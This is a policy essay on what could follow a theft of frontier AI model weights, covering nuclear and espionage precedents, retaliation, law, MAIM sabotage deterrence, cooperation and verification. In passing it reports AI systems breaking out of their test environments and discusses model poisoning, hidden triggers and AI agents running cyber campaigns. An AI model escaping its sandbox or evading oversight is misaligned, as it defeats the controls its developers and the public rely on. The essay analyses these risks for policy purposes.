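In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed a spy ring in Canada. The ring included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the wartime atomic project who had given the Soviet Union reports and small samples of uranium. The story became public in February 1946, while the US Senate was drafting a law on atomic energy. The senators replaced a section in an early version of the bill on disseminating scientific information with one on controlling information.

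Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act that August. It gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs and on the plants that made it. It also created a category of "restricted data" that was secret from the moment it was produced, even if a private scientist with no government contract produced it. The FBI had to investigate people before they could see this data. The act ended nearly all atomic cooperation with Britain, despite secret wartime agreements that most members of Congress did not know about.

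The spy case was only one reason for the law. Many in Congress already wanted to keep the bomb American, and they would have passed some form of state control anyway. But the case helped the side that wanted secrecy, and it probably hurt Britain's position because May was British.

The act came too late to stop Klaus Fuchs from handing over the plutonium design. It did limit what he could learn about later American work, since he was back in Britain, where he kept spying until 1949. The act had a larger effect on Britain itself, which decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. The two countries resumed full cooperation on weapons only in 1958. French politicians reacted similarly to the June order, within days calling it a reason for Europe to have AI that no foreign government could switch off. A long lockdown after a theft could therefore add competitors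 to the race, though slowly, because Europe has so few chips.

### The Cox Report and the weapons laboratories

In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published its finding that China had stolen secret information about seven American nuclear warheads, including the W-88, the most advanced design in the arsenal. Officials had suspected the loss of W-88 secrets since 1995, when the CIA obtained a Chinese document that described the warhead. The strong reaction came four years later, after newspapers reported the suspicions.

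The government acted before the report was public. In March 1999 the Energy Department had Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos, dismissed. In April it halted work on classified computers at three weapons laboratories for about two weeks. Prosecutors later charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling secret files, though never with spying, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for the government's treatment of him.

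Congress ordered lie-detector tests for thousands of laboratory staff and restricted visits by foreign scientists. The National Research Council concluded in 2002 that such tests were too inaccurate for screening employees. In its example of 10,000 employees, including ten spies, a test strict enough to catch eight spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. An AI laboratory that used the same method to look for an insider would lose the work of many honest engineers while it investigated them.

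Congress also created the National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly independent agency inside the Energy Department, to run the weapons laboratories. The change didn't quickly fix security. In 2000 two hard drives with weapons secrets went missing at Los Alamos and turned up behind a photocopier. In 2014 a panel set up by Congress judged that the reform had failed to create the effective organisation legislators wanted.

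The harm to research is harder to measure. Asian American academic groups urged scientists to boycott the laboratories, and many staff of Chinese origin felt under suspicion. China seems to have made little use of the secrets by April 1999, when an American intelligence assessment found that the spying had helped its weapons programme but had not led to any apparent modernisation of its deployed nuclear forces.

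### The case for a state-run project

The best-known argument for a government project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who had warned its board about Chinese espionage. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would take charge within a few years and that the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's). Aschenbrenner argues that a private company can't keep out a determined foreign intelligence service and shouldn't command a technology that could decide a war. On this view, a single national project could have military security and a clear chain of command, and it could use part of its lead to work on safety because it wouldn't be competing with other American laboratories.

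*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the Gladstone AI report behind Mahmood's claim about routine thefts, says China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. A confirmed theft would make that much easier to believe. Even *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, finds it plausible that the danger of stolen weights would lead the government to intervene. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, makes a case for public ownership that has little to do with China, arguing that oligarchs shouldn't control something so dangerous.

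A theft would weaken the safety argument for merging American laboratories. These laboratories are close behind one another, while the best Chinese models have trailed by about seven months. A merger before any theft would remove the nearest rivals, and the combined project could use most of those seven months to proceed more cautiously. After a theft, the nearest rival might be the thief, whom no American merger could absorb.

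The security argument is also weaker than it looks. The Manhattan Project, the usual model for such a plan, was an army programme with strict secrecy, but Soviet spies still got the design of the bomb. A merged project would have fewer sites to guard, but a successful thief would get the work of several laboratories.

Opponents of centralisation worry most about concentrated power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favours a partnership between companies and allied governments, accepts that this would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one and be more bureaucratic than the market. Today, if a laboratory cuts its safety work, competitors' staff can point it out, and employees who disagree can leave for a competitor. A single secret project would remove both checks and give whoever controlled the government sole command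 of the most capable AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by contrast, argues that centralisation may be crucial if the state is to keep control of society at all.

A state project could also lose many of the people it needs. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that people with undergraduate degrees from China made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than people with undergraduate degrees from the United States. Few of the Chinese citizens among them could expect to get a security clearance. Some might return to China with practical knowledge that the stolen weights don't contain.

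The remaining objection is that a takeover could provoke China. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps to bring that contest about. Beijing can see today's American laboratories as, at least in part, companies chasing customers. It could hardly see a merged project under military guard that way, and would have a strong reason to build its own. China may do this whatever Washington decides, and its government already has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones. But a takeover meant to stop the next theft could persuade Beijing to put far more money and chips into catching up, which might matter more than the stolen copy.

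## Would the government retaliate, and what could retaliation achieve?

A lockdown or takeover applies to the developer that lost the weights, but a government that knows who took them can also act against the thief. It may want to punish the thief, deter future thefts, stop the thief from using the stolen model, or slow the thief's whole AI programme. These four aims need different tools and timing, though people often call them all "imposing costs".

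A government can still punish the thief three years after the theft, but stopping the thief from using the model is worth much less once free models have caught up with it, which may take only a few months. Retaliation can deter other would-be thieves only if they hear about it, and sabotage usually depends on secrecy.

| Tool | What it can do | Main limit after a weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Punish an insider or spy whom the police can arrest | Foreign hackers can stay at home |
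| Sanctions and Entity List | Punish companies that use the stolen model, and warn others | An intelligence agency has little American business to lose |
| Chip controls | Slow the whole programme and limit how many copies the thief runs | A small operation needs few chips |
| Expelling diplomats | Remove spies who might help with the next theft | Hackers can work from abroad |
| Cyber sabotage | Delay a training run or disable a data centre | The thief can keep copies elsewhere |
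| Physical attack | Destroy a data centre | Could start a war |

None of these tools would recover the stolen copy. Chip controls come closest to limiting its use, but the US government already applies them, so it has fewer new restrictions to threaten. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the November rule on overseas data centres covers countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more.

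Enforcement can also be slow. On 24 November the Commerce Department blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies tied to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of routing Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) dates the investigation to 2024. Someone who stole model weights could get nearly all the benefit of the model in that time.

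### The case against Linwei Ding

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the best recent test of what American courts can do about stolen AI secrets. Ding started uploading Google's files to a personal account in May 2022, and police arrested him in March 2024. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

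Economic espionage is the more serious charge and is harder to prove, because prosecutors have to show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown this. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government there. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that Ding's known ties were to Chinese companies.

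The timing also mattered, because it was only in late 2023, months after the uploads, that Ding applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government and wrote of helping China build up its computing power. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, add that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company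 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, along with MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given it seed money, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures" without saying what they would be. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), so they have little effect on a firm with no American investors.

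The U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) authorises sanctions on foreigners over significant thefts of American trade secrets. The government did not use it for three years. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the first sanctions under the Act, imposed in February 2026 on a Russian broker and two companies.

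Someone who stole frontier weights would probably get a longer sentence, since the weights are worth far more than design documents. But prosecutors would have the same trouble linking an insider to a foreign state, and they could rarely arrest a hacker who worked from China. They sometimes catch a foreign officer who travels, though. In 2018, Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who was after American aviation secrets. It extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years in 2022. These cases also take years. Ding was sentenced two and a half years after his arrest and more than four years after his first upload.

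### Sanctions in three phases

Sanctions require less proof than a criminal trial, and they can hurt companies whose staff never leave China. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, published in 2026, proposes that Washington use them in phases against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax:

1. The Commerce Department puts the three firms on the Entity List and normally refuses licences to supply them. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a firm is acting against American security or foreign-policy interests.
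2. The president declares a national emergency over the misappropriation of frontier AI, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. American cloud companies may then no longer rent the firms computing power for training. The government can also freeze the assets of individual executives and engineers, and of the resellers who ran the fraudulent accounts.
3. If the firms carry on, the government freezes their own assets and those of any company they own at least half of. It can then sanction foreign cloud providers and chip smugglers that help them.

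The later phases make up for weaknesses in the Entity List. Listed Chinese companies have gotten around it by setting up new subsidiaries within weeks, and it doesn't stop a Chinese developer from training on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

Most of this plan would also work against a company that used stolen weights. The trade-secret sanctions from the Ding case might even work better. Just Security's article doesn't recommend starting with them, partly because nobody knows whether courts would treat a model's answers as trade secrets. There is much less doubt that weights a developer keeps under guard would qualify.

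The plan's conditions for easing pressure would be hard to apply to a weight theft. Each phase has its own conditions, such as a verifiable commitment to stop distilling. After a theft, the obvious condition would be to delete the copy, but nobody can verify that. Washington could instead demand that a company withdraw any product built on the stolen model, but that wouldn't work if the thief were an intelligence agency with no product to withdraw.

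Stan reported a delay over DeepSeek's listing, so it is also unclear whether Washington would take even the first step. If the stolen model were already on sale, the most likely public response would be indictments and sanctions on a few smaller companies. If it were an unreleased model that sped up AI research, part of the response would probably be secret.

### What international law allows

No general treaty bans spying in peacetime. States punish foreign spies under their own criminal law while running spies of their own, and most international lawyers conclude that espionage itself does not violate international law. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by experts convened by a NATO-affiliated centre, takes this view of cyber espionage but adds that the methods used can still be illegal. Governments disagree about whether merely breaking into computers in another country violates its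 sovereignty. France has said that it can, while Britain has doubted that any such rule exists.

A government can always respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, and it doesn't have to prove that the theft was illegal to do so. It may expel diplomats without giving a reason, and it may generally refuse export licences or impose sanctions.

Disrupting the thief's computers is harder to justify, because it would normally be illegal itself. It can be lawful as a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise illegal act that answers an earlier illegal act by the other state. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main conditions in 2001:

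- The other state must really have broken international law. A victim that blames the wrong state becomes a lawbreaker itself.
- The aim must be to make the other state stop and repair the harm. Punishment is not a lawful aim.
- The measure must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and must not involve force.
- The victim must normally demand compliance first, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

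A weight theft may fail the first condition if it counts as ordinary spying. The lawful aim is also hard to meet, because it is too late to stop the copying by the time anyone finds out. The victim could still demand that the thief destroy the copy, as a form of repair.

A government would need much stronger legal grounds to use force. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. Copying a file injures nobody and leaves the victim's machines running. A government could argue that the thief was about to use the model for a devastating cyberattack, but it would need evidence of the planned attack as well as of the theft.

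### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which relies on the threat of sabotage. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed it in 2025. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, so its rivals would sabotage its project rather than let it finish. If states expect this, they have little to gain from seeking dominance.

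*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists forms of sabotage that could escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It notes that the threat of sabotage alone may persuade states to hold back. The proposal's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help.

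MAIM is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, so it is poorly suited to a completed theft. Its natural targets are data centres, which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes as so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. A thief, however, can keep copies of a stolen model in a dozen places. The threat of sabotage might still stop the thief from running thousands of copies to automate AI research, because that takes a big data centre. It would do little to stop an agency from running a few hundred copies to look for flaws in foreign software.

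The two sides would also disagree about who had upset the balance. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* wrote that weight theft is arguably a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between states. Beijing could then see a theft as restoring the balance and American sabotage as a new bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If they are right, a theft could make the thief less likely to attack, while making the victim more likely to do so.

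Critics doubt that MAIM would work even for its original purpose. Wildeford and Delaney compare it with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable and the victim can usually see who fired. But AI advances in small steps, and no single step seems worth a war. A cyberattack might also fail, or the developer might rebuild. The saboteur would also risk retaliation, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

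Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. No rival has taken down the American power grid, although the US government has never said exactly how it would respond to each kind of cyberattack. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a project no matter who the saboteur would be. This is reasonable for stopping a visible project, but it doesn't help a victim of theft, who has to know who holds the copy before striking the right data centre.

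Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which gives in to the threat loses its programme, just as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push a determined state towards less dangerous research and make it spend money on protection. Their reply is fair but limited, since it implies that MAIM may slow a race without stopping it.

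AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would struggle to see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Of the objections to deterrence, this one matters most after a theft, because the victim would know exactly what the stolen model could do when it was taken but could see very little of what the thief had done with it since. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race itself for this and want states to agree on inspections and other checks.

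Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, gives some idea of what sabotage can achieve. It wrecked perhaps 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. A delay of that length would help a developer with a seven-month lead a lot, but the victim of the theft would have to keep finding new ways into the thief's systems to prolong it.

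### The Farewell affair

In the 1980s Western governments learned how the Soviet Union was stealing their technology and used the knowledge against it. Early in 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer in the section that collected scientific and technical secrets, began passing documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He handed over about 4,000 in roughly a year. President François Mitterrand told President Ronald Reagan about him at a summit in Canada in July 1981. The documents showed what technology the Soviet Union had taken and what it still wanted, and named many of the officers collecting it.

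The allies responded secretly at first. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the response, wrote in a CIA journal in 1996 that American agencies slipped doctored products and designs into the Soviet supply line. He said that faulty computer chips ended up in military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and bad plans disrupted chemical plants.

In April 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials. French diplomats reportedly justified the expulsions by showing a Soviet counterpart one of the documents Vetrov had leaked, which may have helped the KGB identify him. Vetrov was by then in prison for murder, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1985. Weiss wrote that the United States and its allies broke up the rest of the collection network in 1984 and 1985.

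The most famous part of the story, a reported explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, is also the least certain. Thomas Reed, another former White House official, wrote in a 2004 memoir that sabotaged control software had caused an enormous blast, but no public document confirms it. Weiss mentions the turbines in his article but no explosion, and a former KGB chief in the region remembered only a minor accident that year, which he blamed on poor construction.

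Even Weiss's more modest claims come from someone with an interest in the operation's success. If the doctored designs worked, it was because the Soviet Union kept stealing for years and the Americans knew what it was looking for. A developer can't alter a model that the thief already has, but it could leave a faulty version for an intruder who comes back, provided its own staff never use that version by mistake. As Lohn noted, Beijing already has reason to worry about hidden triggers in foreign models. A thief who suspects a trap has to spend time testing everything it takes.

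The expulsions hurt Soviet intelligence collection because it depended on officers stationed in Western cities. Expulsions would do much less against hackers who work from their own country, though they could remove the people who recruit insiders.

### How retaliation could feed the race

China has recently responded quickly to American measures. The Pentagon's June listing covered Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and two weeks later Beijing restricted exports to ten American military-related firms, according to Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. sanctions restricting its exports* (2026). Beijing's measures that day also restricted government purchasing and covered 56 American entities in total, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

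The American laboratories have little business in China to lose. According to Just Security's article on sanctions, Beijing's more damaging reply would probably be to limit critical minerals, since the United States can barely process heavy rare earths. This could hurt many industries that had nothing to do with the theft, and they would lobby Washington to back down.

An exchange of sabotage could escalate more easily if AI agents carry it out. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* observes that decades of cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because people planned them carefully and could call them off. AI agents that run whole campaigns work faster and may spread beyond their targets. If one got into a system linked to nuclear weapons, the other side might take it for the start of an attack. If the stolen model is good at hacking,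 the thief can also use it to strike back.

Both sides would also start protecting their data centres. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the US promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its data centres and deliberately makes its progress hard to judge. They call it risky. Hardening takes money and engineers away from research, which slows the race a little. But hiding progress makes each side more likely to assume the worst about the other when planning, and in the worked example of Greenblatt's sequence, the victim raced because of its pessimistic estimate.

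Retaliation can also cut off useful contact. Researchers at a blacklisted company are often the people who would discuss AI accidents or safety tests with American colleagues, and cautious lawyers may advise against any meeting. Just Security's sanctions plan therefore includes an exception for talks on AI safety and risk. The exception would have almost no downside, and a government could write it into the first sanctions order.

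Chip controls slow the thief for as long as it needs American chips, but they also give Beijing more reason to spend on Chinese ones. If that spending succeeds, Washington loses its most useful tool for limiting what a thief can do with a stolen model.

### The cost of letting a theft pass

The argument for retaliating anyway is mostly that it could deter the next theft. Just Security's article says that Chinese firms expect to gain a lot from distillation and face almost no consequences, and that better technical defences can't change this. Anyone considering stealing weights would have the same incentives and more to gain. If the first theft brings only a protest, other states will conclude that they can steal weights without serious consequences too.

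A penalty deters only if its size multiplied by the chance of suffering it exceeds the gain. Banerjee guesses that some states might pay $100 million for a frontier model. Suppose the victim has a 50% chance of discovering the theft, investigators then have a 50% chance of identifying the thief, and the government then has a 50% chance of acting. The thief faces a one-in-eight chance of punishment, so the penalty would have to cost it more than $800 million. These odds are invented, but they show why the penalties in the Ding case would not worry a government. Cutting a company the size of Alibaba off from American technology might well cost that much, which is also why Washington hesitates to do it.

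Raising the odds of discovering a theft and identifying the thief may be easier than raising the penalty. If each became 90% likely, the necessary penalty would fall to about $250 million. Faster reporting by developers and better security monitoring would both help, and neither gives Beijing a reason to retaliate.

Deterrence has worked at least partly before, since the threat of sanctions helped bring about a cyber agreement between the United States and China in 2015. The United States was asking China to stop stealing commercial secrets for Chinese companies, while both governments kept spying for national security. Frontier weights belong to a company but matter to armies and intelligence agencies, so either government could claim that stealing them was ordinary national security spying. A threat would be more believable if the United States said before any theft that it would treat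 stealing weights differently from such spying, and named a response it was prepared to carry out.

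## Could a theft make the rivals more willing to cooperate?

In the summer of 2015 the United States was preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking, and by late September it had reached an agreement with China on hacking. Some people in the online debate about securing AI models think a weight theft could also leave rivals in a more stable position, because each would then have a similar model.

A theft makes the victim less confident that it can stay ahead. A developer that has lost one model can't be sure of keeping the next, so its government has less reason to plan around a permanent lead. The thief can't count on keeping up either, because its copy will become outdated and it probably has too few chips. If both sides conclude that they can't safely gain a lasting lead, an agreement to go slower becomes more attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a pause is possible if the shared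 danger is high enough.

### Warning the thief

After a theft, both sides run the same model, with the same faults. Suppose the victim discovers, months later, that the model sometimes breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's systems did before the Hugging Face break-in. The stolen copy will probably do the same unless the thief has retrained it. The victim has a selfish reason to warn the thief, since an AI agent that escapes onto the internet from a Chinese data centre could easily damage American systems.

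The thief could also check the warning by running a test the victim describes on the stolen copy and seeing whether the fault appears. Rivals with different models would have to take each other's word or ask to inspect each other's systems.

An intelligence agency might still prefer to keep quiet, because if it knows which inputs make the model fail, it can use them against any system the thief builds on the copy. The thief may also suspect that the warning is a trick to stop it from using a good model, and the doctored designs of the Farewell affair would give it reason to. A thief that acts on a private warning also comes close to admitting the theft. The victim could avoid that problem by warning every government at once, but criminals would then be more likely to learn of the fault too.

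### Lost trust and politics at home

A state that has just broken into an American laboratory will have trouble persuading Washington that it would keep a promise about AI. A president who offered to slow American developers after a theft would be accused of rewarding it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously for sanctions powers over distillation, a milder offence. Beijing couldn't easily negotiate over a copy it denied having, so any agreement would probably cover AI in general and leave the theft out.

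The events of September 2026 suggest that a dispute about copying needn't prevent talks. Just over two weeks after the American agencies' advisory on distillation, Xi Jinping came to Washington on a state visit. Asia Times reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were both due to be at the top of the agenda. The two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI. But no American company had lost its lead because of distillation, so both leaders could set the accusation aside more easily than they could a theft.

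### A clear lead or near parity

People who favour cooperation disagree about whether a theft would help it, mostly because they disagree about when rivals bargain best. Greenblatt argues that strong security, in place before a theft could happen, would let the United States keep a larger lead and negotiate from a better position. In the worked example from the same debate, a theft cuts the victim's pessimistic estimate of the time it has left from 17 months to five. The participant who devised the example thought the two sides would need those months to work out how to check each other's compliance and share power and benefits credibly.

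Others take the opposite view, that uncertainty does more harm than parity. Suppose two states are equally matched, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. If being behind would be terrible, each invests more to be safe, then sees the other's extra investment and adds to its own. Two states that can examine each other's models have less reason to do this. Critics answer that parity may be less stable in AI than in nuclear weapons. A state with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from more, but a state that leaves a powerful model idle might lose badly to one that uses the same model to build a better one.

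The political scientist James Fearon's work on why states fight costly wars suggests a way to compare the two views. Suppose the winner of an AI race takes everything, which is worth 1, and racing carries a risk *r* of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. The leader thinks it would win with probability *p*, and its rival thinks that it would itself win with probability *q*. Racing is then worth (1 − *r*)*p* to the leader and (1 − *r*)*q* to the rival. If a deal removes the risk and splits the prize, both can do at least as well as by racing only if:

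(1 − *r*)(*p* + *q*) ≤ 1

If the two sides agree about the odds, *p* and *q* add up to 1, a deal is always possible, and the size of the lead affects only how they divide the prize. But too much optimism can rule out a deal. With a 20% risk of disaster, a deal is possible only if *p* and *q* add up to no more than 1.25.

| | Leader's estimate of its own chances (*p*) | Rival's estimate of its own chances (*q*) | Sum | Is a deal possible? |
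|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 90% | 40% | 1.3 | No |
| After the theft, cautious thief | 60% | 50% | 1.1 | Yes |
| After the theft, confident thief | 60% | 70% | 1.3 | No |

The numbers are invented, but in this model a theft helps only if it lowers the victim's confidence more than it raises the thief's. The model also assumes that both sides would keep the deal. A leader whose advantage is growing has trouble convincing anyone that it will still share the prize next year, so a clear lead may not always be the best position to bargain from. The participant who wanted more months for negotiation also worried that a leader working in secret would use that time to seize power.

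The history of nuclear arms control gives some support to both sides. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its weapons once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. The two countries agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in numbers. That was almost 23 years after it tested its copy of the stolen plutonium design, and the two had come close to war over Cuba in between. Near parity may have made a bargain possible, but only very slowly. A theft of model weights would also give the victim more reason to negotiate, but it would leave less time to reach an agreement, because a stolen model may keep its value for only a few months.

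### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The best precedent for a deal between the US and China about stolen secrets began in May 2014, when American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies including Westinghouse and US Steel. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues.

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed a much larger theft. Hackers had taken the background-check files of about 21.5 million people, and officials suspected China. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said publicly that American spies would have done the same if they'd had the chance. The administration treated it as ordinary espionage and concentrated its threats on commercial theft.

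President Obama had authorised sanctions on foreign hackers that April. In late August, a few weeks before Xi was due in Washington, officials told reporters they were preparing to use this power against Chinese companies. A senior Chinese security official then flew to the United States for several days of talks. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage. They also promised to help with each other's cybercrime investigations and to set up a hotline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

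This was a notable concession because, as The Cipher Brief pointed out, Beijing had never before formally acknowledged that it conducted cyber operations. Many American specialists expected little from the agreement. A strategist at the security company FireEye told Congress in a *Statement for the Record* (2015) that it might at best reduce the pressure from Chinese hackers.

Known break-ins did fall sharply. FireEye examined nearly three and a half years of activity by 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or on its behalf, according to SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*. The groups broke into 60 to 70 networks a month at their peak, but only about five a month by the spring of 2016.

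It is hard to give the agreement most of the credit, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier, according to FireEye's own summary, which Strategic Study India (2016) reposted. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese cyberespionage is down. That's a win for Obama's diplomacy* connects the start of the decline to the indictments, and the steepest fall, in July 2015, to the new sanctions power. That would still be a success for American pressure, but more for the threats than for the agreement that followed them. FireEye also pointed to military and political reforms inside China, which Xi had his own reasons to carry out.

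Some of the hacking may only have moved or become harder to see. China Digital Times (2016) quotes a Washington Post report that some of it shifted to Taiwan, India and Japan. A year after the deal, the Council on Foreign Relations noted a finding by the security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. John Carlin, a senior Justice Department official, agreed that attacks on American targets had become fewer but more focused. One sceptic told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was too small to show whether hacking had risen or fallen.

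Some companies remained targets. Fortune (2016) reported that FireEye knew of at least two American firms that Chinese hackers broke into in 2016, though FireEye had no evidence that the hackers stole data. Both firms had government contracts, so the hackers may have wanted military information, which the agreement allowed them to seek. Prosecutors later charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacks that included taking navigation technology from Trimble, an American company, in January 2016, less than four months after the agreement. They didn't accuse the Chinese government of ordering the hacks.

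By November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, was saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against companies that run other firms' computer networks. A trade war had worsened relations by then, which may have left Beijing with less reason to hold back. It is also possible that the ministry's more skilled hackers had taken over from the army's and never fully stopped.

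The agreement probably gave some American companies a year or two of relief. A similar agreement would be much less useful for protecting weights, because a 90% fall in break-ins doesn't help a developer if one of the remaining break-ins reaches its best model. It would also have to name weights explicitly, since stealing them isn't clearly either commercial or national security spying.

Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, argued that the intelligence private security firms collect could make cyber arms control agreements workable. That intelligence could help check a promise to stop hacking, because investigators can compare the promise with the break-ins they find on their clients' networks, but it is poorly suited to checking what a state does with model weights it has already stolen.

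### Nuclear weapon locks

The United States has also tried to help a rival make its weapons safer. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could set one off without the code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to adopt something similar, because a warhead fired by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as one fired on Moscow's orders. That December John McNaughton, a Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would learn of them, but the engineering details stayed secret. The Soviet Union later used locks of its own, though it is uncertain how much the American hints contributed.

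Details are harder to share than ideas. After 2001 the United States spent tens of millions of dollars helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but didn't give it the locks used on American weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that legal limits were one obstacle, and that Pakistani officials feared the devices would contain a secret off switch. A thief would have the same worry about any safety software the victim offered for the stolen model. A written description of a safety test would be easier to accept, because the thief's engineers could build the test themselves.

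The comparison with warhead locks fails for some kinds of safety work. Methods that make a model follow its operators' intentions also make it more useful to them, whereas a lock didn't make a Soviet warhead more powerful. A victim that shared its alignment methods could therefore help the thief get more use from the stolen model. Governments would probably share warnings and tests first, and training methods last, if at all.

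### What an agreement would have to verify

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls verifiable deletion of weights an "unsolved problem", even for a developer that wants to prove it has deleted its own model. Training leaves copies on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief would face the same difficulties in proving deletion, and would also have a reason to keep a copy.

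Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier development, and the paper is about what would make such a halt impossible. It covers models that can cause catastrophic harm or help build others that can, including those that automate AI research. Barnett says that once such a model exists, governments have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them, and running them takes far fewer chips.

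| Promise | How the other side could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the copy | No known method | A hidden copy fits on one drive |
| Run the copy only for agreed purposes | Monitor every cluster of chips that could run it | A few chips may be enough |
| Give the copy to nobody else | Intelligence, and watching for it abroad | Nobody can prove that a file hasn't spread |
| Train no stronger model | Monitor large data centres | Better methods lower the number of chips needed |

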